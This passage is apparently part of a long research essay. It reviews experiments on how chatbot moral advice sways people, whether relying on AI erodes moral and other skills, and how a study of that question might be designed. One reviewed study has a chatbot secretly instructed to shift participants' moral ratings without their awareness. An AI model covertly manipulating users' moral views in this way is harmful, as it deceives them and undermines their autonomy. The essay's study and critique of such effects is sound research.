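Removing the argument made no significant difference to how far people followed the advice, whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people want an easy way out of a dilemma and take whatever advice they are given. They think people justify this to themselves afterwards, much as Haidt describes. Their evidence is that participants who had followed ChatGPT's advice rated its moral authority lower than the moral advisor's (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6, when the advice included an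 argument) but rated its advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The advice was identical, so these participants seem to have made up for the chatbot's lower authority by finding its advice more convincing.

That explanation fits, but the ratings are weaker evidence than they look because they cover only people who followed the advice. Slightly fewer people followed ChatGPT. If some participants expected more of a chatbot, those who followed it would be those the text had impressed most, and their ratings would be higher even without self-deception. As planned in advance, the researchers also excluded everyone who could not correctly say afterwards what the advice was and who gave it. This may have removed people who paid no attention to the advice, which would make its influence look larger.

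### Deference and persuasion

Suppose the clinic's manager is leaning towards a warning, reads the software's recommendation to report the nurse, and decides to report instead. If the manager does this because the software recommends it, that is moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone or something else holds it, without seeing the reasons. But if the recommendation also mentions last year's receptionist, and the manager realises that a warning would be unfair to her, the manager is responding to a reason. The two often mix, since a reason can seem more convincing when it comes from a trusted source.

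An experimenter who records only a manager's final decision cannot tell whether the manager deferred to the software or weighed the reasons it gave. The difference matters if the software is unreliable, because a manager who defers will be wrong whenever the software is wrong, while one who weighs the reasons can accept a good point and ignore the rest.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, designed three studies to distinguish deference from other reasons for following the advice. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others, because few people will ever face a dilemma such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. They reasoned that if people defer, the advisor's reputation should matter, and a recommendation without reasons should be as effective as one with them.

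In the first study, participants rated human advisors more trustworthy than AI but were equally persuaded by both. In the second, participants used a real language model that the researchers had altered to give either sensible or inappropriate, rambling advice. The quality of this earlier advice made no difference to how far they followed the model's later recommendations. In the third, the model gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd reasons seem to have put people off.

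Giving reasons did not make participants more likely to follow the advice, which suggests deference, but they did not defer more to an advisor with a better record, although that would have been sensible. Landes and colleagues infer that people judge each answer separately, checking it for obvious faults and accepting it if it seems good enough. This differs from automation bias, in which people overlook other evidence, because these participants had no other evidence.

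Another possible reading is that a bare recommendation reminds people of reasons they already accept. Someone who reads "you should pick up the litter" can easily supply the argument, and would then be responding to reasons even though the advisor gave none. This is less plausible for the footbridge dilemma, where following the advice to push means approving of something most people reject. Asking participants to explain their new judgement would help a little in testing this reading, although people are good at inventing explanations.

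### Chatbots with a moral theory

Most people who consult a chatbot exchange several messages with it. To study such conversations, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally killing an innocent person, and the other from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again. The conversations were short, averaging about two and a half exchanges per dilemma.

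Counting how often people approve of harming one person to help many is a poor measure of how utilitarian they are, because some people approve simply because harm does not bother them much. The researchers therefore used a method called process dissociation. Half of the dilemmas are conflict cases, in which a harmful act would do a great deal of good, such as torturing a suspect to find a bomb. In the other half, a similar act would do little good, such as torturing a suspect to find a can of paint. Concern for consequences favours the harm only in the conflict cases, while a rule against harm forbids it in both. Two numbers follow from the share of harmful acts that a person rejects:

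- Utilitarian inclination, U = share rejected when the harm does little good − share rejected in conflict cases
- Rule-based inclination, D = share rejected in conflict cases ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose Anna and Ben both reject 3 of the 10 harmful acts in the conflict cases. Anna also rejects 9 of the 10 acts that do little good, so her U is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and her D is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. Ben rejects only 4 of those 10, which gives him a U of 0.1 and a D of about 0.33. A simple count of the conflict cases would have made them equally utilitarian. In fact Anna cares about both rules and results, and Ben cares much less about either. (The formula breaks down for someone with a U of 1, because it would divide by zero, so the researchers had to exclude a few people.)

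Each chatbot moved its users towards its own theory and left their inclination towards the other roughly unchanged. The scores below are standardised, so a change of 1 is about one standard deviation.

| | Before | After the discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based inclination, users of the rule-based chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian inclination, users of the utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

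Both shifts are large, and after two weeks about 72% of the first and 81% of the second remained. Lyu and colleagues take this persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. Politeness towards the chatbot is at least an unlikely explanation, since the chatbot was no longer there. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so someone who decided after a discussion that torture was acceptable in the bomb case may have remembered that answer and stuck to it.

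The second experiment gives some evidence that the influence spreads to new questions. After discussing the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies that neither chatbot had mentioned, including compulsory organ donation, a ban on most private gun ownership and the use of torture against terrorists. The rule-based chatbot made its users more inclined to judge by rules, which in turn lowered their intention to vote for each of the 11 policies and their agreement with 10. The largest effect on agreement was about half a point on a seven-point scale, for a policy guaranteeing free choice on abortion. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect on views of any policy, possibly because people who agree that results matter can still disagree about what the results would be.

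It is strange that the same shift should turn people against abortion rights, gun control and torture. Lyu and colleagues predicted this because every policy was new, and a person who wants to avoid doing wrong may prefer to change nothing. Asking about the repeal of existing policies would show whether the chatbot made people more principled or only more cautious. The estimates are also indirect, because they combine the chatbot's effect on the inclination, which the experiment tested, with the link between that inclination and people's policy views. That link could partly reflect other differences between people, such as religion.

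Both chatbots always gave reasons, so these experiments cannot separate persuasion from deference as cleanly as experiments that remove the argument. But the effect on policies that nobody had discussed suggests that people took away more than the chatbots' verdicts.

### Five minutes, a counterargument and a unanimous group

A short conversation with a chatbot may be enough to change people's moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it discussed neutral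 topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average, and to 6.8 after two weeks. Ratings that it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 after two weeks, though only 26 people had such ratings and came back for the follow-up. After the neutral conversations, the average stayed at about 5.4. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed by smaller amounts and less consistently.

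The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them, which could explain some of the change. Ratings in the neutral condition already averaged close to the middle, so they had less far to drift. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out, but choosing the direction at random would have been safer. The neutral condition also does not show how much of the change would have come from discussing the act with anyone for five minutes. The claim that participants did not notice the influence is based on the fact that they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and nobody seems to have asked them directly.

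*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 56 younger adults and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Participants first judged the footbridge dilemma and a milder version, in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one person. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against their judgement, read the argument aloud and judged again.

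| Reversed their judgement | Younger adults | Older adults | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% | 32% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The age difference in reversals was not quite statistically significant, but older adults moved significantly further along the scale in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who changed sides had lower scores on most of the cognitive tests. Tamura and colleagues suggest that these people may have used the argument to save mental effort. Finding the decision difficult predicted who would change sides, but trust in AI and experience with chatbots did not.

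A reversal could be as small as a move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate", and some people would have made that move if the experimenter had simply asked again. The study had no group that was asked again without advice, and none that heard the argument from a person. Before any advice, 27% of the study's participants approved of pushing the man. If the people in the experiment by Krügel and colleagues started from a similar figure, ChatGPT's advice against pushing barely affected them, and almost all of ChatGPT's influence came from persuading people to approve of an act they would normally reject.

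In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiment in which people go along with a group that gives obviously wrong answers. Their 165 participants in Russia judged 18 dilemmas. One group answered on a video call with six actors, and two others answered after hearing recordings of a robotic voice that was presented as an AI. The actors and the recordings mostly gave answers that went against common moral norms. The researchers report that an AI that justified its answers in a sentence or two influenced people about as much as the actors did, and clearly more than an AI that gave only answers.

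This seems to contradict the finding that arguments make no difference. People may need an argument to accept an answer that seems wrong, but not to accept one that seems defensible. However, the study is too unclear to rely on heavily. It measures the distance between a participant's answers and a set of reference answers, and the paper treats a small distance as conformity. But according to the paper, the reference answers came from the control group, whom nobody had tried to influence. If so, a small distance would mean that people had kept to normal answers, and the ranking would be reversed.

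Participants gave each answer aloud and also wrote it down privately. With a group of human actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that explained itself and 0.8% for the AI that did not. Participants often pretended to agree with the actors but rarely with the AI, so people who say they agree with a chatbot probably mean it.

### Distrust and refusal

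People say they distrust moral advice from machines. In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett (2025) found that people preferred human advisors and were especially wary of utilitarian advice, whether it came from a human or a machine. According to the University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*, even participants who agreed with the AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future.

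This distrust appears to do little to stop people following a machine's advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that people trusted human advisors more but still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice. In a dissertation with four studies, Wolff found no meaningful difference between the influence of human and AI advice, including on people who had already made a decision. Whether they revised it depended on how helpful they found the advice. Asking managers whether they trust the clinic's software would therefore be a poor way to find out whether they follow it.

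There is better evidence of resistance in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, where 121 people could choose between advisors. Each participant filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read replies from three chatbots to eight everyday dilemmas. In one, they had to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the replies went roughly like this:

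- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- Go to the party, because keeping your commitments will strengthen your reputation.
- Stay at home, because you can only be a good friend if you do not exhaust yourself.

In 40% of cases, participants chose the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose the one that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. This counts against the idea that people only want a machine to agree with them. It also suggests that they care about reasons when they can compare several answers side by side, which participants in the other experiments could not do.

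The "opposite" decision was opposite only to the option a person's values favoured, which the researchers worked out from the questionnaire. They never asked what that person would do, so someone who values friendship might still have been planning to stay at home. The preference also disappeared when participants picked an advisor for new tasks without seeing what it would say.

For those tasks, participants could also refuse all three, and did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who should draft a message for them to check, and 38% of choices about who should act on their behalf. The consulting and acting tasks used the same six situations, so their rates can be fairly compared, but the drafting tasks used different ones. Participants with stronger values refused more often to consult an advisor or let one draft for them. In the drafting tasks, the third of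 participants with the strongest values refused 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest.

People evidently distinguish between hearing advice and giving up a decision. But in 62% of the hypothetical choices, they would have let a chatbot act for them, on matters that included screening job applicants and answering an apology. Real choices could differ in either direction. People might be more careful when a friendship depends on the message, or they might be tired and let the chatbot answer.

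### Moral verdicts in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used one Claude model to filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated several kinds of risk to the user's autonomy in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

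One of the risks that a model rated in conversations with an AI was that the AI's values would replace the user's. A conversation counted as mild if the user occasionally asked for the AI's opinion on values but kept the final say. It was moderate if the AI became the judge of right and wrong, for instance if the user regularly asked whether they were a good person. In severe cases, the user systematically handed moral judgement over to the AI. The model's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating a mild case as moderate would still count as agreement.

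Severe cases made up between 0.01% and 0.076% of conversations, or between 150 and about 1,100 in the whole sample. The researchers analysed 7,883 moderate and severe cases together, about one in 190 conversations. In these, users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts themselves and rarely objected to the answer.

The figure of one in 190 is a share of all conversations, and most people were not asking about anything moral. Software development alone accounted for about 40% of conversations. The share of moral conversations in which the AI acted as judge would be more useful, and it must be considerably higher. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, although this includes false beliefs and scripted actions as well as moral verdicts.

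The researchers do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since children reasonably defer to their parents and patients to their doctors. They looked for signs that users had ended up with judgements that went against their own values, and found none. This is only weak evidence that there were no such judgements, because the researchers could detect one only if the user came to regret it and said so in the same conversation. Users seem to have acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and in some of these they expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had written and later said things like "it wasn't me".

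Transcripts cannot show why a user accepted a verdict. Someone who writes "you're right" after being told to leave a partner may be deferring to the chatbot, may have been persuaded by its argument, or may have decided weeks earlier and wanted someone to agree. Transcripts also cannot show what the user would have done without the chatbot. The experiments can show this for groups of people, but only for dilemmas the researchers chose.

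### What a dilemma on a screen can show

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment. When two similar groups read opposite advice and their judgements end up 50 points apart, the advice is almost certainly the cause. The result is weaker evidence of how much the same advice would sway someone making a real decision.

These results are hard to interpret partly because of the dilemmas used. In the footbridge dilemma, participants are supposed to accept that a stranger's body will stop the trolley and that nothing else will. Lyu and colleagues point out that some people may refuse to push him because they doubt it would work, and a measure of moral principles would then reflect those doubts. Krügel and colleagues chose the footbridge dilemma for their follow-up because advice on it had been surprisingly influential before, which makes it a favourable case for finding an effect.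 Advice also influenced people in the everyday dilemmas used by Landes and colleagues, which are closer to what people ask chatbots about, so the effect is not limited to trolley problems.

Participants also lose nothing by changing their minds about a stranger on a bridge. The clinic's manager, however, knows the nurse, will have to tell her the decision and can sleep on it first, all of which should make the manager harder to influence. Experimenters could raise the stakes by having a chatbot advise people on how much of their payment to give to charity, but a few dollars would still matter much less than someone's job.

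In other respects, people may be easier to influence outside the laboratory. In most of the experiments, the researchers chose the advice, often so that it contradicted the participant. A manager who asks a chatbot describes the case first, and a manager who likes the nurse will probably mention how worried she was before mentioning the neighbour. The chatbot may then repeat the manager's existing view with more confidence. People are less likely to check advice that agrees with them, and an experiment that measures only changes of mind would not detect this influence.

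Experiments also give dilemmas to everyone, including people who have no doubt about the answer, whereas in ordinary life people mostly ask for advice when they are unsure. In the study by Tamura and colleagues, those who found the decision difficult were the most likely to change their answer, so people who take a moral problem to a chatbot may be easier to sway than the average participant.

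## Whether ethical ability declines when machines do the judging

Being easily swayed is a different weakness from being unable to judge. A manager could change their mind about the nurse after ten minutes with a chatbot and still be just as good at working out what she and the neighbour are owed. Teng and colleagues retested people two weeks after a conversation to see whether their views had changed, not whether they had become worse at forming them.

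To find out whether this ability declines, researchers would have to test people's moral judgement without software, let some of them rely on it for a while, and then test everyone again without the software. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Most of the relevant evidence comes from other skills, such as arithmetic and programming.

### The direct evidence

Poszler and Lange reviewed 45 publications, up to the end of 2023, on how intelligent decision support affects people's ethical decisions. Only five were empirical, all from 2020 or later. From this literature they concluded that users might deliberate better, feel more motivated to act, decide more in line with their own principles, and act more ethically. They also identified three risks for society: moral deskilling, slower moral progress, and decisions for which nobody is responsible. They expect more deskilling from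 systems that give answers than from systems that guide users through a process.

These are predictions, and Poszler and Lange name the lack of empirical evidence as an important limitation. Two of the 45 publications in their review are Vallor's papers, so the review is not fully independent evidence for Vallor's argument. One experiment in the review, by Ebrahimi and Hassanein, found that people using a data analysis tool recognised a moral issue more readily when the tool showed the demographics of the people in the data. That result is encouraging, but the experiment only measured what people notice with the tool's help.

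*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) is much broader. It included 937 papers, 584 of them empirical, but only 21 of the empirical papers were about AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports. On moral deskilling, it found mostly conceptual papers and narrative reviews, plus one quasi-experimental classroom study with a modest result. Because the review covered only harms, it can't show the balance of good and bad effects. But solid evidence of moral decline, if it existed, ought to appear in a review of this kind.

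*Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a project plan from the Australian National University, proposes a direct experiment. Participants would make moral decisions unaided, with partial automation or with full automation, and then get a chance to cheat on a task. The plan contains no results. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because people who cheat usually know that cheating is wrong. More cheating after full automation would point to weaker resolve, which Rest's model separates from moral reasoning. A single session is also a very short time in which to lose a skill that took decades to build.

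### What happens to other skills

In one worrying case from medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether endoscopists at several centres risked losing skill after working with AI in colonoscopy. Their study was observational, so other changes at those centres could also explain a decline.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they only had to type "answer?" to get the answer. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everybody the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. The second experiment repeated this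 with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension.

| Final three problems, without help | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (307 people) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

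The first row probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anybody who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and even weak participants could meet that threshold when a chatbot supplied the answers. They excluded 41 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 people with it. In the second experiment, they screened people before introducing the chatbot. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

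Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to do fractions. Much of the gap is probably missed practice, because the people without AI had just done a series of problems alone and most of the others had not. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the people who had used AI also gave up sooner. Instant answers may change their sense of how long a task should take, and people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of.

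In the second experiment, 61% of those with the chatbot said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for the group without a chatbot. Because participants chose how to use the chatbot, this result does not show that hints are harmless. The 12% who ignored the chatbot solved 89%, even though they had worked alone, as had the group without one. Whatever led them to ignore it probably also made them better at the final problems, and a pretest of three easy fractions did not detect this difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same weakness, because participants decided for themselves whether to ask for AI help with logic puzzles. Those who had asked later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

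Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library by completing two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. Those who used AI averaged 50%, against 67% for the others. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes it as 17%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The quiz gap was widest on debugging, the skill that someone supervising a machine needs most.

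Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, collects several longer or larger studies:

- Bastani and colleagues gave some of about a thousand high-school students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics. Their practice results rose by 48%, but they scored 17% lower on a later exam without it.
- Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.
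- Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later.

Fan concludes that this evidence does not support any claim about the whole population in either direction. Most of it is also about learning, and apart from the colonoscopy study, hardly any concerns people who had long mastered a skill before letting a machine take over.

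### Feedback instead of answers

If handing over the effort causes the harm, software that leaves the effort to the user should do less harm. Bastani and colleagues gave a third group of students a tutor that offered hints instead of solutions. These students improved even more during practice, by 127%, and had no detectable deficit on the exam. A small deficit could have gone undetected, but this is much better evidence than the comparison of hint-seekers in the fraction experiment, because the researchers decided which students got which tutor.

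An experiment by Kumar and colleagues, which Fan also describes, comes closest to ethics. They had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. Participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large effect. The nurse on the dementia ward has to respond well to people in distress, so at least one morally relevant skill seems to improve when a person practises it and a machine gives feedback.

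Metacognitive feedback goes further and only prompts people to reflect on their own work. Alsaiari and colleagues tested it on 329 students over a semester. The odds that a student revised their work were about three times higher after directive feedback than after purely metacognitive prompts, and combining the two worked best. Novices often did not know what to do with a prompt to reflect. The trial measured whether students revised, not whether they learned, so reflective prompts may still have other benefits. But the result suggests a problem for EthXpert, which gives users empty fields and relies on them knowing how to begin.

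A middle course is for the system to explain without recommending a decision. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), people who received an AI's explanation but no recommendation averaged 0.342 on a learning score, compared with 0.138 for people who received minimal feedback on their decisions. A replication confirmed the difference. In the clinic, the software might explain why privacy law treats some breaches as worse than others and leave the manager to apply that to the nurse's case.

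### From fractions to ethics

There is good reason to doubt that these results apply to moral decisions. In the fraction experiments, everybody who made a mistake saw the correct solution. Moral decisions rarely come with such feedback, so a manager who leaves them to a machine misses fewer chances to learn.

People also practise moral judgement in daily life, as Hovd's reply to Vallor assumes, whereas an engineer who stops writing code at work may not write any elsewhere. If a clinic manager thinks through 20 moral questions a week, at work and outside it, and the clinic's software takes over 3 of them, the manager still gets 85% of the practice, provided that a chatbot does not answer the other 17.

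Poszler and Lange report that Eisikovits and Feldman expect moral deskilling at work to spill over into private life. If it does, skill presumably carries over too, so practising moral judgement at home should help to maintain it at work. Poszler and Lange also cite Nigel Biggar, who thinks that automation may weaken some virtues, such as physical courage among soldiers, while others, such as prudence, grow to compensate.

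The mechanism, however, seems general. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) that people build abilities by attempting, failing and revising, and that nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings. Someone who reads a machine's moral verdict likewise sees the result without going through the process. They also include in this process deciding which problems deserve attention and answering to other people, both of which are central to ethics. The argument is theoretical, but the reading experiment gives it some support, since the effect on unaided performance was not limited to arithmetic.

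Giving up early may matter even more in ethics than in arithmetic. People who stop thinking about the nurse after thirty seconds can mistake their first reaction for a conclusion, whereas they would know that a skipped fraction problem was unsolved.

The Australian National University plan adds an argument about reasons. If a high court replaced its written judgments with an AI that ruled without explanation, lawyers would learn to predict its rulings and gradually stop working out what the law required. Managers whose software gives verdicts without reasons might similarly become good at guessing what it will recommend. Current chatbots give reasons, which weakens the argument, but the reasons help only if people read them.

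Because moral errors are hard to score, a decline in ethical ability could also go unnoticed. A programmer who can no longer debug will soon have a program that doesn't run, but if a clinic's managers became worse at ethics, there would be no such visible failure. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that their judgement hasn't declined.

The case for concern is stronger for beginners, because most of the experiments studied people who were still learning. The evidence barely supports a prediction about someone with twenty years of practice.

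### What a test of moral competence measures

A test of moral ability should not simply reward people for agreeing with the examiner. *Ethical decision-making in academic contexts* (Jedličková, 2025) describes the Moral Competence Test, in which the psychologist Georg Lind tried to avoid this. People read two short dilemmas, judge what the main character did, and then rate six arguments for and six against on a nine-point scale. Lind wanted to know whether they could recognise a good argument for the side they reject.

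Here is a shortened version for the nurse's case, with ratings from −4 to +4. A good argument for reporting might be that the neighbour has a right to know, and a poor one might be that head office likes reports. All three managers are invented.

| | Clara | David | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good argument for reporting | +3 | +3 | +4 |
| Poor argument for reporting | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Good argument against reporting | +3 | −3 | 0 |
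| Poor argument against reporting | −3 | −3 | −4 |
| Score | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The result, called the C-score, is the share of the variation in a person's ratings that the quality of the arguments explains:

C = 100 × variation explained by quality ÷ total variation

Eva's ratings average zero, so her total variation is the sum of their squares, 16 + 0 + 0 + 16 = 32. Her average is +2 for the good arguments and −2 for the poor ones. Replacing each rating with the average for its quality and summing the squares gives 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16, half of the total. Clara responds only to quality, and David only to whether an argument supports his side.

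A manager who consistently preferred the poor arguments would also score 100, because the formula measures only how consistent the manager's preferences are, not whether the manager prefers the better arguments. To decide which arguments are better, Lind relied on Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which not all psychologists accept. Because the test supplies both the dilemma and the arguments, it cannot show whether people would have noticed a dilemma or thought of any arguments themselves. A nurse who had spent three years reading a chatbot's lists of pros and cons might do well on the test and still struggle to come up with arguments without the lists.

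Lind also developed a training method in which a facilitator presents a dilemma, participants split into two groups based on whether they agree with the main character's decision, and the groups exchange arguments without having to reach a consensus. Jedličková used it in monthly seminars with 17 doctoral students of applied ethics. Their average C-score rose 23%, from 38.07 to 46.84.

This is weak evidence that the training worked. There was no control group, and the students first took the test in the academic year after the discussions began, because no validated Czech version existed earlier. The 23% is therefore a change between two points during the training, and practice with the test or another year of studying ethics could explain some of it. Poszler and Lange mention a different kind of training, a video game with messages of social reinforcement, which led to higher levels of socio-moral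 reasoning.

Jedličková also reports that medical students' C-scores commonly fall during their studies. If so, moral competence can decline without any AI, and a hospital that tested trainees before and after installing new software could easily blame the software for a decline that would have happened anyway.

Even good evidence that training improves ethical ability would not show that the ability fades quickly without practice. People who learn to ride a bicycle as children, for example, can still ride one decades later.

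### A decline in which nobody loses a skill

People could also become less moral as a group without any individual changing. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes this possibility in a mathematical model of people who let AI systems act for them.

Suppose two clinics exchange references for staff who want to move between them. Each can write an honest reference or a glowing one to get rid of a troublemaker. The clinics are an invented example, but the numbers are the ones Ao and Wu use to illustrate the model.

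| Payoff to your clinic | Other clinic is honest | Other clinic lies |
|---|---|---|
| Your clinic is honest | 3 | 0 |
| Your clinic lies | 5 | 1 |

Selfish managers care only about these payoffs, so they always lie. Fair-minded managers also value mutual honesty in itself, which raises its worth to them from 3 to 6. They would rather be honest with an honest partner, but they cannot tell in advance who is fair-minded. Suppose 40% of managers are fair-minded.

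1. Without AI, a fair-minded manager who expects honesty with probability *p* gets 6*p* from being honest and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) from lying. Honesty is better only if *p* is above one half. At most 40% of managers would be honest, so everybody lies and gets 1.
2. A "moral AI" becomes available that can write only honest references, and the other clinic can see who uses it. Fair-minded managers are honest with its users, while selfish managers exploit them.
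3. If nobody else uses it yet, a fair-minded manager who adopts it gains 5 on meeting another fair-minded manager (6 instead of 1) and loses 1 on meeting a selfish one (0 instead of 1). Adoption pays as long as more than one manager in six is fair-minded.
4. As more people adopt it, the benefit of adopting shrinks, because fewer partners remain whose behaviour it would change. With 40% fair-minded managers, adoption settles at 70% of them.
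5. Counting only the payoffs in the table, fair-minded managers now average about 1.31 and selfish ones 2.12. Both do better than before, but the selfish do best.
6. The type with the higher payoff spreads, for instance because successful clinics grow and others copy them. The fair-minded share falls from 40% towards one sixth, where nobody adopts the moral AI any more and everybody lies again.

Without the moral AI, the fair-minded share would have stayed at 40%, because both types earned the same. The good intentions of the fair-minded had no effect, but did not reduce their earnings either. In the model, this comparison applies when the initial share is between one sixth and one half.

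Ao and Wu also vary the assumptions. If each clinic recognises the other's AI only 80% of the time, commitment is worth less and the decline stops earlier, at about 21%. If the AI has a loophole that lets its user lie 10% of the time, adoption stays attractive for longer and the share falls to about 16%. If clinics can refuse to deal with anyone who does not use the moral AI, everybody may end up using it, in which case both types earn 3 and the decline stops, but outcomes that favour the selfish are also possible.

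Ao and Wu stress that this effect is evolutionary and that no individual's moral preferences erode, so it doesn't support the claim that people lose moral skill. Their model also concerns an AI that acts for its user, which is far more automation than advice. Managers in the model are matched at random for a single exchange, whereas real clinics in the same town would soon learn which of them lie. Studies of individuals would miss this effect, because researchers who tested the same managers every year would find no change in any of them, even as fair-minded managers became rarer.

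### An experiment that could settle it

To study loss of skill, Fan proposes linking people's records of AI use, with their consent, to separate tests of what they can do alone. The study would also vary at random whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. Researchers could add this to the simple comparison of new nurses trained with and without recommendations on hospital wards where patients sometimes refuse their pills.

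1. The researchers assign whole wards at random, since nurses on the same ward copy one another. On some wards the software shows only facts, such as the patient's history and the relevant law. On others it also recommends a response, and on the rest it asks questions but recommends nothing.
2. Each group includes newly qualified nurses and nurses with at least ten years' experience, so that the researchers can tell a failure to learn from a decline.
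3. The experiment lasts three years. Everybody takes a test without software at the start and every six months. At the end, the researchers switch all the software off for three months and test everybody once more, to see whether any lost skill quickly returns.
4. Besides case notes with planted problems and some undisputed cases, the tests include written analyses that raters score without knowing the nurse's group. The C-score could be an additional measure but not the main one.
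5. Nurses keep a diary for one week in each half-year of the moral questions they thought through, at work and at home. This would show whether daily life really makes up for the lost practice.

The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. By a common rule of thumb, a study with a good chance of detecting an effect needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people per group, where *d* is the difference between groups in standard deviations. Detecting an effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's, 0.738, would require about 30 people per group. The effect on solved problems in the better fraction experiment was only 0.19, which would require about 440. At that size, a study with three groups at each of two levels of experience would need more than 2,600 nurses, and randomising whole wards would raise the number further. A smaller study could detect a collapse in moral ability but would probably miss a slow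 decline.

The positions on ethical decision support predict different results in the final tests without software.

| Position | Nurses who got recommendations | Nurses who got questions |
|---|---|---|
| Build systems that give answers | About as good as nurses who got only facts | No clear advantage |
| Build systems that guide the process | Worse than the other two groups | Better than the other two groups |
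| Keep moral judgement out of machines | Worse than nurses who got only facts, especially if newly qualified | Somewhat worse too, if the software does the noticing for them |

If the new nurses who got recommendations fell behind but the experienced ones did not, Vallor would be right that relying on machines keeps people from developing moral skill, but wrong that it erodes the skill they already have. Hospitals could then keep the recommendations from beginners. If neither group fell behind and the diaries showed plenty of moral thinking at home, the objection from daily life would have passed a serious test.

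The researchers should also record how well patients fare while nurses are using the software. Nurses who got recommendations might do worse without the software but treat their patients better while using it.

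## Whether a good decision is enough without understanding

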